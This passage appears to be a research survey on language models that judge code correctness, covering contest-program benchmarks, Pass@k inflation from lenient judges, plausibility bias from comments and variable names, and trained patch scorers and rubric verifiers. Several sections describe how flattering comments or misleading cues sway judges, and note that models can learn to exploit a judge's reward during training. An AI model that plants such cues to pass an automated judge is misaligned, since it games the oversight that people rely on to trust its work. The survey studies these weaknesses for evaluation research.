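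The judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the code. When they saw only the code, 12 judges averaged 79% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 62% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger programmer. Part of the gap may come from the problems, because a pair exists only where the writer sometimes fails, and a stronger writer fails on harder problems. Either way, judging gets harder as the programmer improves. In a stricter test, the judge had to prefer a correct answer to every incorrect answer among five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 82% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers and 42% of its own.

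In the benchmark's grading experiment, QwQ-32B graded solutions separately and gave the correct one a higher grade in 46.1% of pairs, a lower grade in 7.3%, and the same grade in 46.6%. AUC counts each tie as half, which gives 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when the same model compared the two solutions directly. When the grades differed, they usually favored the correct solution, but the 69.4% figure doesn't show this because it includes the ties.

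### Contest programs, two thirds of them wrong

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test of judges that read code without running it. Its benchmark, USACO-JUDGE, has 900 C++ programs that five models and five human competitors wrote for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. One third pass the official tests. The rest range from programs that get almost nothing right to ones that fail only a few tests. The 630 programs in the hard tier are for problems from the upper divisions.

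The researchers tested nine models without tools and with one attempt per program. Each model gave a verdict and, if it flagged a possible bug, wrote a small program to generate an input that would expose it. Because two thirds of the programs are wrong, a judge that rejects everything scores about 67%. The last column below follows from the precision and recall that Deng and colleagues report for acceptances in the hard tier.

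| Judge | Accuracy | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 80% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.9% | 76% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.4% | 68% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 80.6% | 70% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.2% | 53% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.9% | 69% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.7% | 51% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.9% | 50% | 25% |
| *Reject everything* | *66.7%* | *0%* | *0%* |
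| Qwen3.6-35B | 64.6% | 25% | 13% |

The three weakest judges score within about two percentage points of the accuracy they would get by rejecting every program. Accuracy alone can make such judges look more or less useful than they are. Always rejecting would match GPT-OSS-120B's 67% accuracy, so that figure doesn't show that the judge is useful. Its verdicts do carry some information, though, because it accepts correct programs twice as often as incorrect ones, and its kappa is about 0.25, compared with 0 for always rejecting.

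The best four do much better, with 81% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never accept a wrong program, so most of their acceptances would still be right even if far fewer of the programs were correct. If only a fifth were correct and the error rates stayed the same, about 84% of GPT-5.5's acceptances would be right. But GPT-5.5 rejects a fifth of the correct programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejects a third. Accuracy for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 is also a few points lower than their rates of accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones imply, possibly because some replies ended without a usable verdict.

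These results are far better than any Crupi and colleagues found in 2025, even though the problems were much harder. But contest problems have precise statements, strict input limits and usually one right output, and each solution fits in a single file. They test whether a model can find a flaw in an algorithm, but hardly test whether it can work out what somebody wanted the code to do.

Training a judge can also go wrong when most of the training programs are wrong. While developing ARBITER, a judge that runs code, Deng and colleagues tried rewarding it only for matching the official verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, guessing "reject" usually earned the reward. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of times the judge used its tools fell from 4.9 per program to less than one.

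### A high score for code that could not run

In all these studies, researchers chose the code in advance. In practice, people often use a judge's score to track a model whose output changes. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a case where the output collapsed but the score hardly changed.

The study repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained further with rewards from running tests, and one trained further with rewards from a model judge. Each version answered 421 short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. The earlier evaluation kept 32 answers per problem from each version, and the repeat generated 128. The judge, the larger Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, received the problem, a reference solution and the answer, and output a single character for correct or incorrect.

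In the first run, about 0.4% of each version's answers were not valid Python. In the second run, the share was still 0.4% for the original model, but it rose to 63.0% for the test-trained version and 66.9% for the judge-trained version. Nearly all the invalid answers had extra or mismatched closing brackets, as in "for i in range(1, len(numbers))):". Python cannot run a program that contains such an error.

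The judge's headline score for the judge-trained version went from 96.7% to 94.0%. That score was Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. If a model has made n attempts at a problem and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures, and it shrinks very fast. If the judge approves 13 of 128 answers to a problem, Pass@1 is 10%, Pass@32 is 98% and Pass@128 is 100%. With 128 answers in all, Pass@128 is simply the share of problems on which the judge approved anything, so a single mistaken approval counts as a solved problem.

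This judge made plenty of mistaken approvals. It accepted 61% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers, compared with 83% of its valid ones, and more than half of the answers it approved could not run. Here is how the original model and the judge-trained version compare on the answers from the second run:

| Scorer | Attempts | Original model | Judge-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 | 84.1% | 68.1% |
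| Judge | 128 | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Judge, valid Python only | 128 | 97.2% | 66.5% |
| Running the tests | 1 | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| Running the tests | 128 | 44.2% | 28.3% |

With one attempt per problem, the judge's scores for the two models differ by 16 points. With 128 attempts, that gap shrinks to less than one point, while the gap on the tests is still 16 points. The difference between the second and third rows is 126 problems on which every answer the judge approved was invalid.

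Nobody knows what damaged the answers. Fetanat lists corrupted model files and faulty loading among the possible causes, but the records needed to identify the cause are missing. Fetanat doesn't blame the training method or claim that either model had learned to fool a judge. Both damaged versions came through the same release process, so they are closer to one case than to two independent ones.

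In a controlled experiment, Fetanat inserted one extra bracket into about 60% of the original model's answers, and the judge's Pass@32 fell by 0.24 points. When virtually every answer had the extra bracket and none could run, the judge's Pass@32 was still 91.9%.

This judge had a correct reference solution, so lack of information can't explain its failure. It may have treated the bracket as a typo in code that otherwise matched the reference. It is also an older model and had to answer without reasoning, so a current reasoning model might well do better. A smaller judge from the same family did better, accepting only about 30% of the invalid answers, and its Pass@32 fell by about 16 points between the runs. However, any judge that sometimes accepts wrong code can inflate a score that counts the best of many attempts. Fetanat recommends publishing the share of answers that parse alongside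 every judge-based score, which requires neither tests nor running the code.

### When the judge and the tests disagree

The tests in the same study can fail correct code. The MBPP problems don't state what the function should be called, but the tests call it by a particular name, so a correct function with another name fails. The judge approved 84% of the original model's individual answers and the tests passed 34%, but that gap is therefore not a reliable measure of the judge's leniency. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the original model's Pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. Together with the unchanged HumanEval results, that would raise the score from running tests from 44% to about 85%, compared with 97% from the judge, so most of the apparent disagreement over 128 attempts came from the missing names.

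Tests can reject correct code for subtler reasons. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, was created because an earlier version had tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. The cleaned-up version still had tests that reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. If a judge accepts one of those solutions, it is counted as a false acceptance.

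Tests can also pass wrong code. Before using CoderEval, Crupi and colleagues checked its test suites and found that an empty function passed for 9 Java problems and a function that only returned a fixed value passed for 17 more. They discarded these problems and those whose own reference solution failed, 86 of the 460 in total. Contest suites are usually more thorough, but *CodeHacker* (2026) found that inputs generated to target particular programs exposed wrong solutions that existing suites had passed. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that agents given a problem statement and one reference solution can also find faults that official suites miss.

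Two programs in USACO-JUDGE that got full marks on the official tests illustrate such gaps. One solves a geometry problem, then runs an unnecessary loop whose number of steps is the square of the number of cows in the largest identical group. With 200,000 identical cows, which the problem allows, the loop would take 40 billion steps and exceed the time limit. The other program uses zero to mean "no minimum was given", although zero is also a legal minimum, so it prints −1 for a one-element input that has an obvious solution.

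Tests written by a model can catch most wrong solutions but also reject many correct ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models judged solutions to HumanEval problems with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, while accepting every solution would have scored about 0.78. When the same models wrote test suites, the suites caught at least 94% of the wrong solutions but passed only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Most of these false rejections came from suites that also failed the standard solution. Among suites that accepted it, no more than 5% of other correct solutions failed. Running a suite on one trusted solution is therefore a very good way to check the suite, provided a trusted solution is available.

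Label errors matter more when the judge is better. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the judge's errors are independent of the label errors. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time, it disagrees with the labels on 32% of programs, and the label is wrong in about one disagreement in nine. If the judge is wrong only 5% of the time, it disagrees with the labels on 9.5% of programs, and the label is wrong in half of those cases. Label errors that were a minor problem in studies of GPT-4-turbo could therefore account for a good part of the disagreements for a judge that scores 91%. The two kinds of error may well be correlated, though. If a judge and a test writer both forget about lists of even length, their agreement makes the judge look better than it is.

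When a judge and the tests disagree, someone has to examine the particular case to learn which is right. Deng and colleagues do this for one kind of disagreement. If a judge produces a legal input on which an officially accepted program fails, they relabel the program as incorrect. If the tests or the judge reject a correct program, no single input can prove that it is correct.

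## Why judges favour code that looks right

Some of a judge's mistakes depend on how the code looks. Suppose someone adds the comment "correct code" above the median function from the first section. Python ignores comments, so the function still wrongly returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. If the comment makes the judge more likely to accept the function, the judge has plausibility bias. This is a tendency to be influenced by features that don't affect what the code does, such as comments, variable names and unused functions.

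General leniency is different from a bias towards code that looks right. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models a lenient judge as one that evaluates an answer properly with probability P_c and otherwise accepts it with probability P₊, whatever the answer is. With P_c = 0.6 and P₊ = 0.8, the judge accepts 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92% of correct code and 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of incorrect code. Adding a comment to the code wouldn't change these rates. A judge can also be strict overall and still strongly favour code that looks right.

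Random inconsistency is a separate fault, in which the judge gives different verdicts on the same code. Repeating the judgment reduces it but doesn't remove plausibility bias, since every repetition includes the same comment. Crupi and colleagues measured GPT-4-turbo's tendency to reject functions after a harmless rewrite. Either fault could cause this, because some of those verdicts might have changed on a second reading anyway. To show bias, researchers have to make the same kind of edit to many programs and find that the verdicts shift mostly in one direction.

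If a test only checks that the score stays the same after edits that preserve meaning, a judge can pass it by ignoring the code. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for testing model judges, therefore also makes edits that change the meaning and should change the score. In early experiments with four judges on tasks such as safety and persuasion, no judge was uniformly reliable.

### Six edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged

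Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran the most detailed test of plausibility bias on code. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they picked one correct and one incorrect solution by human programmers, 2,000 programs in all, and removed the comments. The incorrect solutions all ran but gave wrong answers. Six reference-free judges then assessed each program before and after six edits:

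- **A comment calling the code correct** made judges more lenient, and it had the largest effect of any edit in that direction. On Python, Llama 3.1 70B went from accepting 49% of the correct programs to 83%, and from 17% of the incorrect ones to 42%.
- **A comment saying that an expert wrote the code** had small and inconsistent effects.
- **A comment saying that a beginner wrote it** made judges stricter in 95% of cases, and moved accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average.
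- **Comments misdescribing the task** made judges stricter in every case but one, with an average change of 15.3 points. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%.
- **Replacing variable names with 24 random letters** made judges more lenient in 80% of cases, with an average change of 4.3 points.
- **Adding a function that the program never calls** moved accuracy by 3.1 points on average, in no consistent direction.

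A strict judge can still be swayed. Llama 3.1 70B initially rejected half of the correct Python programs, but two words were enough to reverse many of those rejections.

The last two edits had clearer effects when they were larger. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge on Python, random names of two or more letters increased acceptance, and longer names increased it further. One unused function had little effect on correct programs, but eight raised the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for incorrect ones. Eight functions also make a program several times longer, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

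Bigger models weren't safer. The misleading task comments moved GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The edits are crude, and one of them, a comment that misdescribes the code, would mislead the next programmer. A human reviewer would be right to object to it, but the judge's task was to decide whether the code was correct, and the comment doesn't affect that.

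### A moved threshold and a blurred view

An edit can harm a judge by making it more or less likely to accept code in general, or by making it worse at telling correct code from incorrect code. Signal detection theory provides a measure of each effect.

The theory assumes that the judge forms an overall impression of each program, which can be placed on a single scale, and accepts the program if the impression exceeds a threshold. Correct programs make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At 0 the judge can't tell the groups apart, and larger values mean less overlap. The criterion c gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

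d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of correct programs the judge accepts, and F is the share of incorrect programs it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means the judge is biased towards accepting programs.

On C++, GPT-4o was right about 89.5% of the correct programs and 58.4% of the incorrect ones, so H is 0.895 and F is 1 − 0.584 = 0.416. This gives d′ = 1.25 − (−0.21), or about 1.47. After the comment calling the code correct, accuracy rose to 94.8% on correct programs and fell to 49.0% on incorrect ones. After the misleading task comments, the figures were 67.1% and 74.5%. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published accuracies, and are not results that Moon and colleagues report:

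| Edit (GPT-4o, C++) | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 41.6% | 1.47 | −0.52 |
| Comment: code is correct | 94.8% | 51.0% | 1.60 | −0.83 |
| Comment: expert author | 91.0% | 42.4% | 1.53 | −0.57 |
| Comment: beginner author | 85.3% | 35.8% | 1.41 | −0.34 |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 67.1% | 25.5% | 1.10 | +0.11 |
| Random variable names | 89.1% | 47.2% | 1.30 | −0.58 |
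| One unused function | 86.5% | 40.8% | 1.34 | −0.44 |

The comment calling the code correct mainly lowered GPT-4o's threshold for accepting a program. GPT-4o accepted more programs, both correct and incorrect, but could still tell them apart about as well as before. The misleading comments made GPT-4o stricter and also reduced d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones, by about a quarter.

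Average accuracy over equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs doesn't show this difference. It was 74.0% with no edit, 71.9% with the comment calling the code correct, and 70.8% with the misleading comments.

With only 200 programs of each kind, each value of d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the C++ figures alone are weak evidence. But across four judges and four languages, the misleading comments reduced d′ by roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.0 Flash on C++ and Python, where d′ hardly changed. The comment calling the code correct never reduced d′ by more than 0.11, and usually increased it slightly.

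A flattering comment can inflate a judge's scores. If every program carried the same comment, a stricter threshold would undo most of the damage. If only some programs carried it, they would have an unfair advantage, and no single threshold would be right for both groups. The harm is worse when the judge becomes less able to tell correct code from incorrect code, because no threshold can restore that ability.

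Moving a model's threshold without also changing its discrimination can be difficult. In experiments on people, changing the rewards for right and wrong answers moves only the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, works the same way, and found that it changed both threshold and discrimination.

Researchers have begun to apply this distinction to AI oversight more widely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model overseer's accuracy can change because it gets better at detecting problems or because it becomes more suspicious. A team that looks only at accuracy could mistake more suspicion for better detection.

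### What later studies found

Moon and colleagues tested mostly 2024 models as judges, and later models are much better at judging code. But irrelevant features still affect them. The July 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* reports that all its judges were unstable, with verdicts sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of the answers.

In the 2025 version of the benchmark, a judge's accuracy could differ by up to 14% depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B tended to choose the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better on code generation when the correct answer came first, but better on code repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was the least affected. This suggests that better judges depend less on position, but position bias is also among the easiest biases to detect.

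Irrelevant cues in the prompt can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the two candidate answers fixed and tested twelve kinds of cue, such as an appeal to authority, a hint that one answer was a refined version, or distracting material. The tasks were code generation, code repair and test writing. Accuracy often rose when a cue favoured the correct answer and could fall sharply when it favoured the incorrect one. A judge's measured accuracy could therefore depend heavily on how a researcher worded the prompt.

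The largest change for the closed GPT-based judge came on test writing, where a distraction reduced accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. Since guessing gives 50% on these pairs, the judge lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. These cues matter in practice because software that manages coding agents often builds the judge's prompt automatically, so a label such as "revised version" can get into the prompt without anyone intending it to influence the judge.

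Zhao and colleagues also found that small judges can fail to give a usable verdict at all. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave one on about 99% of inputs, but a general-purpose Qwen model did so on only about 44%, and often kept writing until it ran out of space. A study that drops the unusable replies measures the judge on only some of the code.

*The effort halo*, a blog post by the software company Faros AI, describes judges with a stable preference for certain coding styles. But adding comments, persuasive language, logging or error handling to the code did not raise its scores, and sometimes lowered them. A judge can thus prefer one model's natural style without being swayed by additions meant to impress it. The finding needs independent confirmation because the company has a commercial interest in its evaluation methods, but it is a reason not to assume that the effects from 2024 apply unchanged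 to newer judges. The detailed results from *CodeJudgeBench* also stop at models from 2025, so they give little evidence of how large these effects are in a judge like GPT-5.5. The section on checking judges without labels covers a further form of favouritism, in which judges prefer code by models of their own family.

### Where judges and developers part

Developers also respond to how code looks, so judges might have learned human taste. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' preferences match developers'. They used about 500 real choices by developers between two model outputs in each of three settings: code completion in an editor, chat about programming, and edits that a developer had requested. They asked 13 judges which output the developer had preferred.

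On pairs where it gave the same verdict whichever option came first, even the best judge in each setting was only 6 to 18 percentage points better than guessing. However, the highest score a judge could be expected to reach is well below 100%. When Mittal and colleagues had annotators look at 30 examples per setting, the annotators' majority view matched the original developer's choice in 83% of completions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits.

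To find out what drove the choices, the researchers listed features on which the outputs differed, such as clarity or error handling. A model scored which output in each pair had more of each feature. They then fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's choices, and compared the weights. Eight features had significantly different weights:

- In chat, judges gave more weight than developers to explanations, and less to details specific to the developer's problem. Developers preferred shorter explanations.
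- In completion, judges gave more weight to whether the code worked logically, and less to whether it was explicit and clear.
- In edits, judges again gave too little weight to clarity, apparently because they mainly checked whether the code contained the requested change.

One completion task was to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. The developer chose an answer that set the first day's result before starting the loop. Of the eight judges whose verdict didn't depend on the order of the answers, five preferred the other answer, which had no special case.

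Only part of this is plausibility bias. The developers were choosing what they wanted to use, not judging correctness, and a judge of correctness should care more about logic than clarity. The preference for longer explanations in chat is more worrying, because an explanation can make an answer more convincing without changing what its code does. Training judges to agree with developers wouldn't necessarily fix this, and could make the judges worse at assessing correctness if developers sometimes choose clear code that is wrong.

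### Why appearance influences the verdict

One explanation is that comments are usually informative. Most programmers write comments to describe what their code does, and a judge that uses those descriptions will often understand the code faster and better. Bayes' rule shows how much weight a comment deserves:

odds of correct code after reading the comment = odds before × P(comment | correct) / P(comment | incorrect)

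The last fraction compares how often the comment appears on correct and on incorrect code. Moon and colleagues put the same comment on every program, so the fraction was exactly 1 and an ideal judge would have ignored the comment. In the signal detection model, a threshold shift of s corresponds to a fraction of about e^(d′ × s). On C++, GPT-4o's s was 0.30 and its d′ was about 1.5, so it judged as if correct code were roughly 1.6 times as likely as incorrect code to carry the comment. For Llama 3.1 70B on Python, the same calculation gives a figure between 2 and 3.

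Nobody knows the true figure for ordinary code, so some trust in comments may be reasonable when their authors are honest and careful. Trusting comments becomes dangerous when the author gains from the judge's approval. A later section covers models that learn to exploit a judge during training.

The other explanation is that the judge reads the code without running it. To find the bug in the median function, a judge has to follow a list of even length through the sorting and the index calculation. It can skip that work by matching the word "median" in a name or comment to the task. The effect of misleading comments fits this explanation well. If the judge compares the task with the comment instead of the code, it will reject many correct programs, and its verdicts will depend less on whether the code works.

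The effect of random variable names also fits, at least for GPT-4o. Its acceptance of correct programs hardly changed in any of the four languages, but it accepted 2 to 8 percentage points more of the incorrect ones. That would happen if a name like "total_sum" helps a judge detect a wrong total and random letters don't. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results fit their suggestion better, since it accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect programs. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

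A judge could avoid being misled by checking each comment against the code, but current models often fail at this. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound code review comments from plausible ones that make false technical claims. On its 359 test cases, GLM-5.3 was right about 70% of the time, and a system built for the task, which searches the repository for evidence before it answers, reached 76.6%. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar weakness outside code, in judges that handle images as well as text.

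### What the remedies achieved

The simplest remedy is to delete the comments before the judge reads the code, so that they can't influence the verdict. *CodeJudgeBench* found that this lowered average accuracy across 12 judges only slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%, and that QwQ-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without comments. Average accuracy was highest, at 71.4%, when judges saw the full response, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge, did best when it saw only the code and its comments.

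Deleting comments leaves names and unused functions in place. A tool can remove many unused functions, but replacing every name with a neutral one would also remove information the judge needs.

In pairwise judging, running both orders and discarding any verdict that changes can remove a large share of the verdicts. Mittal and colleagues report accuracy both for the consistent verdicts alone and for all pairs. Accuracy on all pairs was 8 to 24 percentage points lower for general-purpose models and 10 to 45 points lower for models trained to judge. In the chat setting, one small judge, Atla Selene 1 Mini, was right in 64% of its consistent verdicts but only 19% of all pairs. If the all-pairs figure counts changed verdicts as failures, about 30% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. Swapping shows which verdicts to distrust, but someone still has to decide those cases,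 and the method can't be used with a judge that reads one program at a time.

Asking the judge to write test cases before it decides sounds more promising, because it directs attention to what the code does. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, changing only the prompt, so the judge could not run the tests. This reduced the effect of misleading task comments on correct programs from 10.8 points to 3.3. It helped much less against the comment calling the code correct, which still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, down from 8.4, and of incorrect programs by 6.7 points, down from 11.7.

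It also made the judge worse on unedited code. Average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%, mainly because the judge rejected many more correct programs. The judge's d′, calculated from the published figures, fell from 1.18 to 0.87, a larger drop than any of the six edits caused for this judge on Python. Like MCTS-Judge, the judge had to work out both the expected and the actual output of each test by reasoning alone.

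## Judging a change to a whole repository without running it

Coding agents mostly change existing software. They produce a patch, which is a proposed change to a code repository. Reviewers usually read it as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added. A three-line patch can depend on hundreds of files that the diff doesn't show, so a judge that reads only the diff can miss what those lines do.

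### What a diff leaves out

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, a Python framework for websites. Django printed two-digit years wrongly for dates before the year 1000, and two agents proposed different replacements for the same line:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # first patch
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # second patch
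```

Given the year 476, the first patch crashes and the second gives "76". The first patch calls "format" on the year and keeps the last two characters of the result. Python's built-in "format" would produce "0476", so the patch would also give "76", but the file defines its own "format" function, which expects a date instead of a number. A model that compared the patches without special instructions concluded that they were equivalent. Without running the code, a judge can discover the crash only by looking up which "format" the patch calls.

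A patch can fix the reported bug and still be incorrect, because it may break other code that relies on the behaviour it changes. The usual test of a patch is therefore that it makes the failing tests written for the fix pass, and that every test that passed before still passes.

A judge with access to the repository may not use it well. Ugare and Chandra gave Claude Opus 4.5 the human fix for an issue and an agent's patch, and asked whether the two would get the same test results. On 200 patches, half of them correct, it was right 86.0% of the time when it saw only the issue and the two patches, and 87.0% when it could also explore the repository and read the tests. Accuracy rose to 93.0% only when it also had to fill in a template that traced each test through the code. Even then, it sometimes guessed what a library function did from its name, or noticed a real difference and dismissed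 it as harmless. The judge saw the human fix, so these figures don't apply to reference-free judging.

### What running the tests costs

Running the tests would have exposed the "format" bug immediately, but someone first has to get the software running. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps: build an isolated environment for the repository, install the right version of each dependency, find the relevant tests, and write scripts to run them and read the results. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of seven minutes of human work per issue, even with a language model helping. The tests then took an average of 50 seconds per issue. A training run that makes eight attempts at each of 64 issues needs 512 of these environments at once, and they tend to crash under the load.

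Many repositories also have no suitable tests. Xu and colleagues selected small, clearly described changes from Python projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. Only 28% of those changes included any change to the tests.

Agents can often write patches without a working environment. Zeng and colleagues ran four strong models on a bare Linux system with none of the repositories' dependencies installed, and the share of issues the models solved fell by only 7.1 percentage points on average. An agent can therefore write many patches for a repository that nobody has set up, but those patches can't be checked in the usual way, by running the code.

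### Scorers trained on past test results

One substitute for tests is a model trained to predict their results. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains one on about 100,000 records of agents at work, each labelled by running tests on the final patch. The model's input is the whole record, including every command and its output, followed by the patch. It predicts YES or NO for whether the agent resolved the issue, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

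Shum and colleagues had an agent make 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified and let SWE-RM choose one. This raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate from 67.0% to 74.6%, and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash's from 51.6% to 62.0%.

They also found that the scorer can choose well and still be a poor source of rewards for reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Two early versions of the scorer were almost equally good at choosing, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. The agent improved steadily when the first version supplied the rewards, but training became unstable and collapsed with the second.

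For example, suppose an agent makes four attempts at an issue, and the scorer gives the two correct patches 0.9 and 0.2 and the two incorrect ones 0.8 and 0.7. The top-scoring patch is correct, so the scorer looks perfect as a selector. But the average score is 0.65, so training that rewards above-average attempts encourages both incorrect patches and discourages one of the correct ones. AUC, the chance that a correct patch outscores an incorrect one, is only 0.5 here, no better than guessing.

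The scorer that worked had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other scorer's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. If a scorer is calibrated, 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed. To measure the error, Shum and colleagues sort the scores into ten bins, compare the average score in each bin with the share of attempts that succeeded, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of attempts in it. If a bin has an average score of 0.9 but only 60% of its attempts succeeded, its gap is 0.3.

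The case for accuracy across all attempts is stronger than the case for calibration. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same issue, so a scorer that overrated every attempt by the same amount would do no harm. The two scorers were also trained on different mixtures of data, so we can't tell from the experiment which of their differences caused the collapse.

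The best agent was trained with a reward that added SWE-RM's score to the test result. It solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone. Passing the tests added 1 to the reward and SWE-RM's score added at most 1, so a patch that failed the tests could never get a higher reward than one that passed. An agent trained on SWE-RM's score alone improved quickly at first but did less well later in training.

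SWE-RM can use the output of any checks the agent ran, but its input also includes the agent's own account of its success. Xu and colleagues leave that account out with R4P, a 32-billion-parameter judge that is given only the issue and four candidate patches and classifies each patch as correct or incorrect. It needs no reference when in use. They trained it by reinforcement learning, and its reward was the share of the four patches it judged correctly.

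Judging patches in groups helped. Models that judged patches one at a time accepted too many incorrect ones. The model underlying R4P was right about 55.9% of single patches and 61.9% of patches in groups, and training raised the group figure to 72.2%. Without special training, GPT-5 reached 76.2% on the same groups and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 73.8%. R4P was still wrong about more than one in four of the 1,340 test patches, about half of which were correct. A developer with a single patch loses the benefit of the group, because the other three places are filled with empty patches.

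In one of its mistakes, R4P contradicted its own analysis, as some of the early judges did. The issue concerned a Django component whose request handler must be converted before the component starts. One patch started the component first and converted the handler afterwards. R4P described this order correctly in its reasoning, then approved the patch on the grounds that the conversion came first.

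### Checklists written from the repository

R4P sees none of the repository beyond the patches, and SWE-RM sees only what the agent chose to open. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have a separate agent explore the repository before anyone judges a patch. It reads the issue, searches the code and writes a checklist, or rubric, of yes-or-no criteria under four headings:

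- whether the edits are in the right place and no larger than necessary
- whether the patch does what the issue asks
- whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests
- whether the code should behave properly when it runs

Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). Another model then reads the patch and marks each criterion 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The score is the share of the total weight that the patch earns:

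S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is its mark.

One of their examples concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Saving a chart that contained a smaller inset chart could crash when the user asked for tight cropping. An agent's patch stopped the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size, and it passed the tests. But the cropping then ignored the inset, which could end up in the wrong place. The real checklist has 22 criteria. Suppose it had only these five, with these weights:

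| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| The reported crash no longer occurs | 3 | yes |
| The change stays within one method | 2 | yes |
| The patch doesn't weaken existing tests | 3 | yes |
| The inset keeps its position and size | 3 | no |
| Tight cropping takes the inset into account | 3 | no |

The patch earns 8 of 14 points, a score of 0.57, which is below the 0.7 threshold that Raghavendra and colleagues use for acceptance in their analysis.

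On patches by Qwen3-32B for SWE-bench Verified, the scores had an AUC of 0.886 against the test results. That figure pools patches for 500 different issues, so a judge could get part of it by recognising which issues are easy. Choosing among 16 attempts at the same issue removes that advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists for this comparison and GPT-5 marked the patches:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
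|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent, then run | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 reading the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
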